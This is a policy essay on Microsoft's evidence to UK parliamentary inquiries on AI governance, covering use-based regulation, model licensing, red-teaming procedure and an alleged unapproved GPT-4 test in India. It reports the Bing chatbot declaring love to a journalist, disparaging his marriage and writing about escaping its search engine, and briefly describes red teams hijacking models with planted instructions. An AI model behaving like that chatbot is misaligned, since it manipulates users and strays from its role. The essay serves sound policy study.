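# Microsoft's Written Evidence to the Commons Inquiry on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence

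## The inquiry and Microsoft's submission

On 20 October 2022 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). The committee asked how well existing British law and regulators could deal with AI, and what the government should add. Microsoft sent a written submission (reference GAI0083), and one of its UK executives, Hugh Milward, answered MPs' questions in person on 22 February 2023. The inquiry ended on 28 May 2024.

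AI and its governance changed a good deal over the inquiry's nineteen months. ChatGPT had not been released when the committee asked for evidence, and by the time the inquiry finished, the UK had a government institute for testing advanced AI models. The dates of Microsoft's statements therefore matter.

### How the committee worked

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs that examines the work of a government department. It picks its own subjects and cannot make law. An inquiry usually starts with a call for evidence, which is a list of questions with a deadline. Anyone may reply, and respondents to this inquiry included a freelance consultant, a schoolchildren's project called Pupils 2 Parliament and the drug company GSK. The committee gives each document it accepts as "written evidence" a reference number and usually publishes it.

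The committee then invites far fewer people to answer questions in a recorded session, called "oral evidence". The transcript numbers every question, and Q97 is the first one put to Milward. Afterwards the members agree a report with recommendations. The government must respond to the report but need not follow the recommendations.

Submissions are normally new documents. UK Parliament warned in its notice for a different AI inquiry in 2024 that the committee could not accept material already published elsewhere. If the same rule applied here, Microsoft could not have submitted one of its existing policy papers, and no such paper can substitute for GAI0083.

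The inquiry page, UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, gives the deadline as 11:59pm on 25 November 2022. Nine oral sessions followed in 2023. Partway through, the committee became the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to match a new government department, so its early transcripts and later reports carry different committee names.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Government paper on a "pro-innovation" approach to regulating AI |
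| 20 October 2022 | Committee launches the inquiry |
| 25 November 2022 | Deadline for written evidence |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 23 January 2023 | Microsoft announces a larger investment in OpenAI |
| 25 January 2023 | First oral session |
| 22 February 2023 | Milward gives evidence for Microsoft |
| 29 March 2023 | Government white paper on AI regulation |
| 31 August 2023 | Interim report (HC 1769) |
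| 16 November 2023 | Government response to the interim report (HC 248) |
| 28 May 2024 | Final report (HC 38) |

The first of the two reports, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), was explicitly interim. The committee had heard 24 witnesses by then. The second, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), closed the inquiry. It was the committee's second report on AI governance, but its title page has "Third Report" on it because Parliament restarts the count in each session. The government answered it in a further paper, HC 591.

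### What the committee asked

The call contained six questions. BCS (2022), the professional body for people who work in computing, used them as the headings of its own reply. In substance they were:

1. How effective is the current governance of AI in the UK?
2. What would make the use of AI more transparent and explainable to the public?
3. How should public bodies and companies review decisions that involve AI, and do people have adequate ways to challenge them?
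4. How should the UK regulate the use of AI, and which body or bodies should oversee it?
5. Is the legal framework fit for purpose, or does the country need more legislation or better guidance?
6. What can the UK learn from other countries?

The six questions concern automated decisions, such as those made by an algorithm that sifts job applicants or flags a benefit claim. The law firm Wiggin, in *House of Commons Science and Technology Committee launches inquiry*, picked out the same concerns from the announcement: biased algorithms in the public and private sectors, a lack of transparency, and the difficulty of challenging a decision made by machine. None of the six covers whether a developer should test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, an issue that took up much of the public debate a year later.

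### The policy on the table

The committee also wanted views on the government's own plans, which in November 2022 consisted of one short paper. The government had promised in its National AI Strategy of September 2021 to consult on regulating AI. The paper followed in July 2022, when the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport proposed what it called a pro-innovation framework. Britain would "regulate AI based on its use and the impact it has" in a particular setting. One set of principles would apply to all sectors, but existing regulators would work out what those principles required in practice, each in its own field. The department also wanted regulators to concentrate on "high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks associated with AI".

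This is use-based regulation, which governs what people do with AI systems and places few rules on how the underlying technology is made. A hospital using software to read scans would answer to the health regulators, and a bank using similar software to score borrowers would answer to the financial ones. The European Union's draft AI Act, by contrast, was a single law covering every sector. According to Computer Weekly, the department thought the European approach would hinder innovation because it was not granular enough.

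Not everyone who submitted evidence was content with this. The Institution of Engineering and Technology told the committee in *Governance of artificial intelligence inquiry* (2022) that new legislation was needed to settle points the law left unclear. Carnegie UK (2022), a foundation that had worked on social media regulation, said it had originated the approach behind the Online Safety Bill, a statutory duty of care enforced by a regulator. Microsoft's preference for regulating uses, which Milward put to the MPs in February, was therefore close to what the government had already proposed and some way from what other contributors wanted.

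When the committee launched its inquiry it expected a fuller white paper before the end of 2022. (A white paper is a formal statement of what a government intends to do, often ahead of legislation.) It came out on 29 March 2023, four months after the evidence deadline. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), ministers kept the July design and set out five principles for regulators to apply:

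- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can dispute an outcome and have it put right

The principles had no legal force at first. Regulators would interpret them with help from a central government team, which would monitor risks across the economy, look for gaps between regulators' remits and support trial schemes for new products. The government expected to give regulators a legal duty to "have due regard" to the principles later, when parliamentary time allowed. Regulators would get the principles and initial guidance within six months, while a draft register of AI risks across the economy would take a year or more.

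The committee's interim report places Milward among the industry voices supportive of the white paper, because of a remark that principles able to outlast changes in the technology would put the UK "in a really good place". But Milward made the remark on 22 February, five weeks before the white paper appeared, so it can only have been praise for the general idea or for the July 2022 version. The UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a later response to the white paper consultation, is better evidence that Microsoft backed the finished policy. In it, the minister counted the company among the plan's supporters, along with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

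### Identifying GAI0083

The evidence list at the back of the interim report has 103 entries in alphabetical order. Microsoft's entry is number 51, has the reference GAI0083, and links to writtenevidence/113847 on Parliament's website. The entry has no date, title or named author.

Searches for the document using that address, its reference number and several likely wordings produced no readable copy. Its length, its structure and which of the six questions it answers are therefore unknown. This account of Microsoft's views has to rely on Milward's oral evidence and on papers the company published later.

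Item numbers on Parliament's website help narrow down when Microsoft submitted its evidence. The IET dated its comments 24 November 2022, and BCS submitted on the 25th, the day of the deadline. Their items are numbered 113757 and 113758. Microsoft's is 89 places later, in a range made up almost entirely of evidence to the same inquiry. Microsoft therefore appears to have submitted in the middle of the usual last-day rush.

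By far the most likely date for Microsoft's submission, GAI0083, is 25 November 2022 or a day or so either side, though this is not proven. Carnegie UK's submission has a lower reference number, GAI0041, but its own copy is dated December 2022. Carnegie UK may have sent it in November and dated the copy by its month of publication, or it may have sent it late. The committee did take some evidence after the deadline, since its list includes a second submission from two Oxford researchers and one from a Metropolitan Police director who appeared before it in May 2023.

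### What a November 2022 date would mean

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. If Microsoft met the deadline, it wrote to the committee at least five days earlier, so GAI0083 cannot contain a response to the public excitement that followed or to the white paper. A submission sent a week late could only just have mentioned ChatGPT, so the uncertainty over the date matters a little.

In a submission from the same batch of evidence (GAI0094), researchers at Cambridge and Valencia wrote about "large, costly, wide-capability foundation models or general purpose AI systems". A foundation model is a large model that other people adapt to many different tasks. Their examples were OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, neither of which most of the public had used. The term "frontier model", meaning a foundation model among the most capable of its time, only became common in policy during 2023. In July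 of that year Microsoft helped to found an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, which has its own section in *Governing AI*, Microsoft's later set of proposals for the UK.

Some people were already worried about the most powerful systems in 2022. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, and the researcher Richard Moulange sent the committee a submission (GAI0071) on how AI might help people develop new biological or chemical weapons, or undermine nuclear deterrence. Someone writing in November could have raised such risks, but the committee had not asked about them directly, and the government had told regulators to leave hypothetical risks aside. If GAI0083 contains nothing on testing frontier models, that would be only weak evidence that Microsoft opposed such testing.

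When Milward testified in February 2023, three months after Microsoft's written submission, ChatGPT was in the news every day. The testimony is good evidence of what Microsoft was prepared to tell Parliament at that point, but much weaker evidence of what the submission said.

### Microsoft's position at the time

Microsoft came to the inquiry mainly as a supplier. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Milward compared what companies like Microsoft make to "Lego blocks", which other firms build into products for their own customers. If the law regulates uses, many of the duties will fall on those firms, and fewer on suppliers like Microsoft. Microsoft therefore had a commercial interest in the argument for regulating uses, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

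The Lego picture was also incomplete, because Microsoft sold finished products of its own and was adding AI to them. Milward talked about building OpenAI's kind of model into Word, Excel and Azure, the company's cloud computing service, and about a new search service then open only to people on a waiting list. Later in 2023, in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft described itself more accurately as "a developer and deployer of AI models, API services, and applications". (An API lets other companies' software call on a model directly.) The public sector was a customer too. The Met Office, the national weather service, was building its latest supercomputer on Microsoft's cloud, and Milward suggested to the MPs that government could use the new AI services to trace the sources of policies and clauses in Bills.

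Microsoft had first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and was its main investor. On 23 January 2023, two days before the committee's first oral session, it announced an extension of the partnership worth several billion dollars. The committee's interest was predictable. *MPs to quiz tech giants on AI regulation* (Mann, 2023), a trade-press preview of the February hearing, brought up the investment straight away. Asked about it at Q100, Milward answered that OpenAI shared Microsoft's values, and that the best arrangement was to support it while it stayed "a sort of independent organisation", free of a big company's bureaucracy. Adrian Joseph of BT, on the same panel, gave a more practical reason for such deals. Start-ups building generative AI, which produces text or images, need enormous amounts of cloud computing, and the big technology companies own it.

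OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear in the interim report's lists of written submissions and witnesses. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind each submitted evidence. Microsoft, as OpenAI's largest investor, was the closest the committee had to a representative of the company that made ChatGPT, but Milward was careful to describe OpenAI as "a separate company".

Microsoft could also point to its Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook that turns the company's general principles, such as fairness and transparency, into requirements for the teams that build its products. *Emerging trends and considerations on how to govern AI* (Larter, 2023), a presentation by Microsoft's director of responsible AI public policy, dates the first version to 2019 and the second to 2022. Microsoft therefore had a developed system of self-regulation before the inquiry began, and it had good reason to hope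 that any British rules would resemble it.

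## Regulating uses or regulating the technology

In his oral evidence, Hugh Milward argued for use-based regulation, the approach the government had proposed in July 2022. Rules on development instead apply to the company that builds the model, often before the model has any customers. They might require safety tests before release, or protection against theft. A country can have both kinds of rule, and Microsoft was asking for both by the end of 2023.

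### Milward's case for regulating uses

At Q103, Aaron Bell, who was chairing, asked about political bias in ChatGPT's answers. Milward said Microsoft would favour "not regulating the AI itself, but regulating the use case", according to UK Parliament's transcript. He gave his reasons later, when Graham Stringer asked about China. Stringer asked whether MPs should worry about AI products reaching "a pretty appalling regime", and then whether Milward feared that China would use Microsoft's own products to repress the Uyghurs.

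Milward's two answers (Q119 and Q120) amount to an argument in four steps:

1. The same technology can serve good and bad purposes.
2. Restricting the technology would therefore cost society the good uses along with the bad.
3. Britain cannot control how China develops AI, but it can control how people use AI in Britain.
4. A supplier can refuse bad uses through the terms of its licences.

His example was facial recognition. He said the same technology could find a cancer in a scan, a missing child, a military target or a citizen whom a regime wants to "haul in". Patients would lose the cancer scans if the law restricted the technology, whereas a law restricting its uses would let Microsoft license it for hospitals and refuse it to the secret police.

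Use-based rules can also outlast changes in the technology. Katherine Fletcher asked whether a Model T Ford and a Bugatti Veyron need the same regulation (Q138). Milward replied that rules on use would cover both, as well as any faster car invented later (Q140). A law against discriminatory hiring, for instance, needs no amendment when a new AI model comes out.

### One technology, good and bad uses

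The cancer example is a weak one. Software that finds tumours and software that matches faces may share a general method, but developers train them on different images and neither can do the other's job. Parliament could therefore ban face-matching systems without affecting cancer scans. The missing child is a better example because the same system could search the same camera footage for a child or for a dissident. A ban would have the drawback Milward described, while a rule on use could allow the search for the child and forbid the other.

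His argument applies even better to general-purpose models. The same chatbot can help a chemistry student and someone planning a poisoning, and nobody wants to take it away from the student. But this is mainly an argument against bans. Testing a model before release or guarding it against theft takes developers time and money, but requiring them to do so doesn't stop the student from using it. Milward treated regulating the technology as if it meant deciding who may have it, but it can instead mean requirements like these.

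### What Britain and its suppliers can control

Milward was right that a British hospital must obey British law even if its software comes from Shenzhen. But that doesn't protect people in Xinjiang, whom Stringer had asked about. Some harm also reaches Britain without any user there, as when a fraudster abroad uses AI to write convincing messages to British pensioners. Owen Larter, Microsoft's responsible AI policy director, made the general point in November 2023, when he told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that AI "presents risks that transcend borders" (*Large language models*, 2023).

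Milward also argued that democracies must stay ahead of China as a counterbalance, and so should not hold back their own developers. If he is right, this counts against any strict rule on Western companies, including one on use. He gave no evidence that lighter regulation would keep democracies ahead.

That leaves the supplier's licence, here meaning a contract that sets conditions on what a customer may do. Microsoft's (2023) written answers to US senators show how much a licence's effectiveness depends on the product. The senators asked how often people in China had accessed MS Celeb, a database of celebrities' faces that Microsoft had put online. Microsoft replied that it had retired the database in 2019 and kept no data on where earlier visitors were. A company can't enforce conditions on people it can't identify, and withdrawing a file doesn't delete copies people have already downloaded.

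Cloud services give a supplier more control because the customer needs continued access. Microsoft told the senators that it had rejected all 25 legal requests it received from Chinese law enforcement in 2021 and 2022. But it had also licensed some of its cloud technology to another company in China, which runs the data centres there and is contractually required to follow Microsoft's policies on government access. It is unclear how well that contract would hold up under pressure from the Chinese state. Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia avoided collaborating on facial recognition in China. This limits development of the technology, which is sensible if nobody can supervise what happens to the results.

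A later case tested Microsoft's terms more directly. In September 2025 the company cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the *Guardian* reported that the unit had used Azure for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft could therefore enforce its conditions against a powerful customer, but it acted after journalists had found the problem. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* later complained that the company had not published the findings of its outside review, which it had promised to publish.

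Google's witness on Milward's panel, Jen Gennai, agreed with him about regulating uses but described a company policy that went further. She said Google would not develop technology for weapons or surveillance and was "not just waiting for how it could be used or misused" (Q120). Google dropped those pledges from its published principles in February 2025. Companies can withdraw limits they set for themselves, which is a fair reason for wanting some limits in law.

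### Who answers for harm

A general-purpose model may pass through several companies before it causes harm. For example, one firm might train it, another might sell access to it, and a third might build it into a legal-advice service, where a customer loses a case by relying on the advice. Rules on use put most of the burden on the third firm because it chose the purpose, but that firm probably can't see the training data and may be unable to correct the model.

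Baroness Harding asked Larter and Meta's Rob Sherman where liability should fall in such a chain. Both wanted to spread it across the whole chain. Larter said developers should be open about what a model can and can't do, and the companies further down should take responsibility for where they deploy it.

Ginny Badanes, who runs Microsoft's Tech for Society programme, later gave MPs and peers a neater formula, "responsibility follows meaningful control", in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Baroness Chakrabarti asked who would be responsible if a model gave someone false legal advice or encouraged a suicide. Badanes said it would depend on whether the mistake lay in the model, in its deployment, on a platform or with a malicious user. That seems right, but the injured person would have to find out which, mostly from the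 companies themselves.

The formula is also hard to reconcile with rules that cover only uses. Peter Swallow, an MP on the committee, pointed out that other models power Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Badanes answered that Microsoft has more control over its own, smaller models, and applies its checks to the others when it deploys them. On her principle, someone else must answer for how those other models were trained, and a law that covered only uses would not regulate that training.

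In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a proposal addressed to Andy Burnham, now the prime minister, Ritchie argues that regulating development as well as use could reduce the total burden of regulation. One developer can fix a fault that thousands of customers would otherwise each have to work around.

### Dangers that come before any use

Milward himself conceded part of the case for development rules. Discussing bias at Q128, he compared AI with social media, where no number of content moderators will fix a problem that starts in the algorithm. "It takes both", he said, meaning attention to how people build a system and to how they use it. Yet when Dawn Butler then asked whether self-regulation had failed, he returned to regulating "the use rather than the AI itself". The two answers are consistent only if companies address design voluntarily while the law covers use, which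 is probably what he meant.

Fletcher then asked about "long-term planning algorithms", which might pursue a goal by disastrous means and which people might be unable to switch off (Q141). Milward said he did not know what such an algorithm was and Microsoft was not developing one. But he agreed that principles should govern how an algorithm operates as well as how it is used, and that Parliament should monitor extreme cases. Three years later, Badanes listed "advanced autonomy, and loss of human control" among the risks that Microsoft's framework for frontier models covers.

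Larter told the peers about more familiar dangers: someone might steal a powerful model, or misuse one to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Rules on use can do little about these dangers. Biological weapons are already illegal, and an AI regulation won't deter someone who wants one. The developer can act earlier by testing the model, securing it or deciding not to release it, but a purely use-based system doesn't legally require it to. This gap is small for bias or hiring decisions, where the law can put things right afterwards, but serious where a single misuse could kill a great many people.

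### Warnock and the European Union

Stephen Metcalfe asked what legislators should do now about dangers that might take fifty years to appear (Q135). Milward recommended following the example of Mary Warnock, the philosopher who chaired a government inquiry into human embryology in the 1980s. He said her principles had lasted because they did not try "to solve very specific technological problems". He wanted the UK to find similar principles for AI and review them regularly.

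British embryology is an odd example for Milward to choose, because it supports his belief in durable principles much better than his belief in regulating only uses. Warnock's 1984 report recommended a statutory licensing authority and a ban on research on embryos more than fourteen days old, and Parliament put both into law in 1990. Laboratories need a licence before they begin, so the law regulates the development of the technology quite strictly.

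By contrast, he criticised the EU's draft AI Act as "a model of how not to do it" (Q143). He said copying it would stifle innovation without solving the problems its supporters had in mind (Q134). He added that international investors increasingly saw the UK as a tough place to do business. Adrian Joseph of BT was less dismissive and thought some elements of the EU's approach were worth considering.

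Milward did not say which parts of the draft he objected to, which matters because much of it regulated AI by its use. The European Commission's original 2021 text sorted most systems by their intended purpose and put heavy duties on uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. EU governments had since proposed duties for general-purpose systems as well, which would have fallen directly on suppliers like Microsoft. He may have objected to those duties, or to having one central law where Britain had many regulators.

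### Microsoft asks for licensing

In May 2023, three months after Milward's testimony, Microsoft called on governments to require a licence, meaning official permission, for the most powerful AI models. According to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?*, the company's president, Brad Smith, launched the proposal in Washington with a five-point "blueprint" and a paper called *Governing AI*.

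In June, Smith told a technology conference in London that a powerful model would probably have to pass a safety review and get a licence, "just like an aeroplane, a bus, and an automobile", according to City AM's *Microsoft rallies behind licensing regime for AI firms to ensure safety*. Later that month he said at Chatham House, "Let's get the companies under control", according to City AM's *‘Get the companies under control!’*. Smith's comparison with cars is better than Milward's, because governments regulate both the technology and its use. The manufacturer has to show that a new model is safe before selling it, and the driver has to keep to the speed limit.

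Microsoft adapted the paper for Britain after the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The company said a year of work with frontier models had persuaded it that regulation should set different rules for each layer of the technology.

| Layer | What it contains | Microsoft's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Products and services, such as a chatbot or a system that helps decide on loans | Existing regulators apply existing laws, sector by sector |
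| Powerful models | A defined class of highly capable foundation models | Developers meet safety and security requirements before release, then need a licence to deploy |
| Infrastructure | The data centres that train and run those models | Operators need a licence, with conditions on security, export controls and human control of critical systems |

The top layer matches Milward's position, and Microsoft welcomed the white paper's plan to rely on sector regulators for that layer. The other two layers are new. A model would need a licence because of its capabilities, before anyone had decided what to use it for. Such licensing could accompany the regulation of uses, but it is incompatible with regulating "the use rather than the AI itself".

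Microsoft's separate proposal for "safety brakes" is closer to the use-based approach. These fail-safe mechanisms would let people keep or regain control of an AI system running an electricity grid, a water supply or city traffic, much as emergency brakes do on a train. The government would decide which systems are risky enough to need them. New legislation would require operators to build the brakes in, and the government would require them to test the systems regularly. The duty arises from a particular use, control of critical infrastructure, but it also affects how engineers design the system. Microsoft also wanted these systems to run only in licensed data centres, as a second layer of protection.

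### Who gains from licences

As soon as Larter had described licensing to the peers, Meta's Sherman said it would limit competition, because large companies like Microsoft and Meta can cope with prior approval but smaller ones can't afford the overhead. He preferred to make companies assess their own models against agreed standards and document the results, which a regulator could inspect afterwards. Baroness Harding compared this to auditing company accounts, and Sherman agreed. Meta had its own interest in the matter, since it let others download its Llama models for free, and a licence tied to approved data centres would make that difficult.

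The Commons committee also warned that established firms may use regulation against newcomers, though it named no company. Microsoft could be suspected of this because it runs data centres for other companies' AI, and its plan would require developers of powerful models to use licensed data centres.

Larter did not address Sherman's point about competition, and nobody pressed him on it. But later in the hearing he applied the same reasoning to copyright, warning that if training data became too hard to obtain, building large models would be "the preserve of only very, very large companies". The best defence of his licensing plan is that it covered only models more capable than those of November 2023, which few newcomers could have afforded to train. Developers have since gone far past that level, so a threshold fixed there would now cover many more of them.

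The British government was moving in the same direction by then. In its response to the white paper consultation, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued for future "targeted, binding requirements" on developers of highly capable general-purpose models. Ritchie complains that Britain still regulates only the use of AI and relies on companies' voluntary promises for the rest.

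### What Microsoft asked for in 2026

In her evidence on 25 February 2026, Badanes praised the UK for distinguishing between "the model level and the use case level". At the end of the session, Sir Desmond Swayne asked the witnesses which two recommendations they most wanted in the committee's report (Q98). Badanes's first was that the UK should adopt "interoperable risk-based obligations for high-impact and high-capability AI systems".

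In that phrase, "high-impact" refers to what a system does to people, so it covers the uses that Milward wanted to regulate. "High-capability" refers to the model itself, whatever its use. "Interoperable" means that British rules should be compatible with other countries' rules, so that a company does not face different demands in each country. Badanes did not mention licences, and "obligations" could just as well mean the documented self-assessment that Sherman had preferred in 2023.

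Her second request was for content provenance, a record attached to an image, video or sound file that shows where the file came from and whether AI made it. People can remove these records, so she recommended combining them with visible and invisible watermarks. This is also a demand on the technology, because the companies that make the tools have to build in the labelling.

The hostility to Brussels had gone, and Badanes did not criticise the EU's AI Act when Baroness Chakrabarti brought it up as one of the more robust approaches. Badanes complained instead that governments were writing so many different rules that they might fail to deal with the broader risks they all cared about. She wanted a shared international base and pointed to aviation, where an aircraft can cross several countries under common safety standards.

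Badanes also offered to write to the committee about what Microsoft had learned from age checks on Xbox, its games service. Microsoft wrote on 16 March, probably to follow up that offer, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights published the letter three days later as *Correspondence from Microsoft on AI, 16 March 2026* (2026).

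## Testing AI systems before and after release

Most of the rules Microsoft came to support for powerful models depend on someone testing the models. A developer can test its own model before release, looking for dangerous abilities and ways to make it misbehave. It can use a staged release, giving a few people access first and fixing problems before giving access to more. Or it can give an outside body, such as a government institute, access to the model.

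These methods have different weaknesses. A company's own testers know the system best, but they work for the people who want to launch it. Staged release reveals problems that nobody thought to look for, but only after real users have run into them. Outside testers have less reason to be lenient but rely on the company for access and time.

It is unknown whether GAI0083 dealt with testing, so Microsoft's earliest known statement to the committee on the subject is Milward's oral evidence, in which he defended staged release.

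### The Bing chatbot

Microsoft launched a new version of its search engine, Bing, about two weeks before Milward's hearing. It included a chatbot that could summarise search results, write poems and hold a conversation. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* technology columnist and early user, had a long exchange with it. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot gave its name as Sydney, declared its love for Roose, wrote about escaping the search engine and claimed that he was "not happily married".

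When Aaron Bell asked Milward whether anything about the public's use of ChatGPT worried him (Q101), Milward himself brought up "the journalist who spent a bit of time chatting to the service" and said Microsoft had learned a great deal from it. Bell then asked whether the incident concerned him and whether Microsoft had known it could happen (Q102). Milward agreed that such issues were concerning but did not say whether Microsoft had known.

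Instead he explained why Microsoft released the product when it did. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee transcript, he says, "We cannot create something in secret, as it were, and then launch it". He argued that a product developed that way would go wrong, so the company had to let some people use it, watch what happened and correct faults "almost in real time". Yusuf Mehdi, who ran Microsoft's consumer marketing, made the same argument to the news site Axios that month. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," he said, as quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

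Google's Jen Gennai broadly agreed with Milward, but she put more emphasis on testing before launch. Her team tried to make each product violate each of Google's AI principles, and early users then tested it further.

When Milward spoke about integrating ChatGPT into Bing, the MPs did not know which model they were discussing. Three weeks later, Microsoft confirmed that the Bing preview had been running on GPT-4, OpenAI's newest and most capable model, according to Fortune (2023). While MPs were asking about GPT-4's predecessor, members of the public were therefore already trying out GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet announced.

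### Was release the only way to learn?

Milward had a point, because testers cannot anticipate everything that a large number of users will type, and a language model may answer the same question differently each time. The harm in this case was also small. Roose had an unsettling conversation, which he described in a front-page story, and Microsoft could change the chatbot for everyone at once because it ran on the company's own servers.

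But Microsoft was learning at its users' risk. *For Chat-Based AI, We Are All Once Again Tech Companies' Guinea Pigs* (Mims, 2023) called the launches a massive experiment in which "we are the test subjects", though people on the Bing waiting list had at least asked to take part. Milward told the MPs that only "a few people" had the latest developments, but on the day he testified Microsoft announced that it was bringing the chatbot to phones. *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes Microsoft is bringing its Bing* (Associated Press, 2023) noted that Microsoft had made major fixes to it less than a week earlier. A staged release protects people only if the company waits long enough at each stage to see whether its fixes work.

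There is also evidence that Microsoft could have learned about the problem sooner. Users in India had complained about the chatbot's behaviour months before Roose's conversation. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, using earlier models, and that the findings had helped with the new Bing. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting its unreleased model into a search engine. If these accounts are right, Bing's problems came more from Microsoft's failure to act on what users and OpenAI had already told it than from a lack of users.

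Fast correction does not help with irreversible harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon, or with a model that people have already downloaded. In November 2023 Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, asked whether a company could recall an unsafe model as a manufacturer recalls a faulty product. Rob Sherman of Meta said it depended on the technology and that the main safeguard was to think about the dangers before release. Owen Larter of Microsoft did not dispute that answer. He had already told the peers that developers should think very carefully before making the next generation of highly capable models open source.

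Milward also presented the choice as one between secrecy and release, which omits options such as paying outside experts to attack a product under a confidentiality agreement or lending it to a government laboratory. Microsoft explained eight months later that it had done extensive private testing on Bing.

### The procedure Microsoft described in October 2023

The British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Microsoft replied in late October with a paper covering nine areas of practice. It used three verbs from an American government standard: to "map" risks is to find out what could go wrong, to "measure" them is to work out how often it does, and to "manage" them is to reduce them. For a frontier model from OpenAI, the procedure went roughly as follows:

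1. OpenAI develops the model on Microsoft's supercomputers. The two companies agree on capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one must go through a review before its first release or its use in a product.
2. Red teams, whose job is to attack a system in order to find its weaknesses, map the risks. They try to draw out harmful content or personal information, or to hijack the model with instructions planted in the material it reads. Other testers use it normally, to see what goes wrong without an attacker.
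3. Engineers measure how common each fault is. One measure is "groundedness", or how well an answer matches its source. An answer that is true but that the source does not support counts as a failure.
4. The product team manages the risks with content filters, standing instructions to the model, links to sources and a gradual release.
5. The Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft runs jointly with OpenAI, reviews a written record of this work and looks at what the model can do.
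6. Microsoft reviews the finished product separately, to check that the safeguards work in the form that customers will use.
7. Testing continues after release. Microsoft had also just begun paying outsiders up to $15,000 for reporting flaws in its AI products, starting with Bing.

These stages overlap. Engineers repeat the measurements whenever the product changes, and red teams try the same attack several times because a prompt that fails once may succeed later.

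This is much more thorough than anything Milward described, and it makes sense to test both the model and the product. A model that is safe enough on its own may cause trouble once it can read web pages, and a filter in the product may limit the harm from a fault that the developer could not remove from the model.

Microsoft used Bing as its worked example, saying that experts had carried out "numerous rounds" of red teaming on the chatbot before the limited preview. Bing's behaviour with Roose therefore supports Milward's claim that private testing misses things. But the paper's remedies include a cap on the number of exchanges in a session, to "limit conversational drift". A tester who had talked to Bing for as long as Roose did might well have found the fault first.

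Microsoft had not yet put all of the procedure in place. It was "implementing processes" to have its central red team examine every high-risk generative product. It was also building up the capacity to bring in independent experts, chosen by Microsoft, before releasing any highly capable model that it might train itself. Their tests would cover biological and cyber risks.

Microsoft and OpenAI ran the Deployment Safety Board jointly and both stood to profit from a launch, so it was not an outside body. Microsoft said the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021, well before any law required them to, and had used them on several frontier models, including GPT-4. It did not disclose the thresholds, the board's members or whether the board had ever held a model back, so nobody outside the two companies could judge how strict the board was.

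### Larter's evidence to the Lords

Larter gave evidence less than three weeks after Microsoft published the paper. He told the peers that developers of highly capable models should be "identifying risks through testing before they launch them". He wanted Microsoft's proposed licences to require this testing, and to require developers to show that they had dealt with any risks they found.

This is a clear change of emphasis from Milward's evidence in February, but Milward was defending a search product that had embarrassed the company, while Larter was discussing future models that might help someone make a weapon. Microsoft could consistently favour staged release for the first and strict testing before release for the second. However, Milward did not draw that distinction, and the search product ran on OpenAI's most capable model at the time.

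Larter acknowledged that engineers had invented the transformer, the design behind large language models, only in 2017, and that safety work still had to progress. He gave the example of evaluation, asking how anyone could design tests good enough "that we can be confident that we are identifying risks". Immature tests would be a problem for a licensing scheme based on test results, because a developer may pass them honestly and still release something dangerous.

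### The test in India

In June 2024, about a week after the committee published its final report, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo alleged in the *New York Times* that Microsoft had bypassed the Deployment Safety Board. He said Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4. Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft did not have the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider launch after it learned of the test. He also said that, in his experience, the companies' safety procedures rarely slowed anything down.

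Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied this, saying the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. This is not fully consistent with the October 2023 paper, in which Microsoft attributed the review of GPT-4 to the joint board's own process, though the predecessor may have been the same board under another name.

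Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but later reporting supports it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book extract by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, says Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not tell the company's directors. It also says he told them the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4 when it had approved only one.

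In April 2026 the *New Yorker* reported that an employee had asked one of those directors, Tasha McCauley, whether she knew about "the breach" in India. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, the magazine described the breach as the release of an early version of ChatGPT without a required safety review. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the matter "was kind of completely ignored".

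According to the Indian newspaper Madhyamam, Microsoft then changed its account and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. One newspaper is weak evidence for such an important admission, but several former insiders tell much the same story, so the test probably did go ahead without approval.

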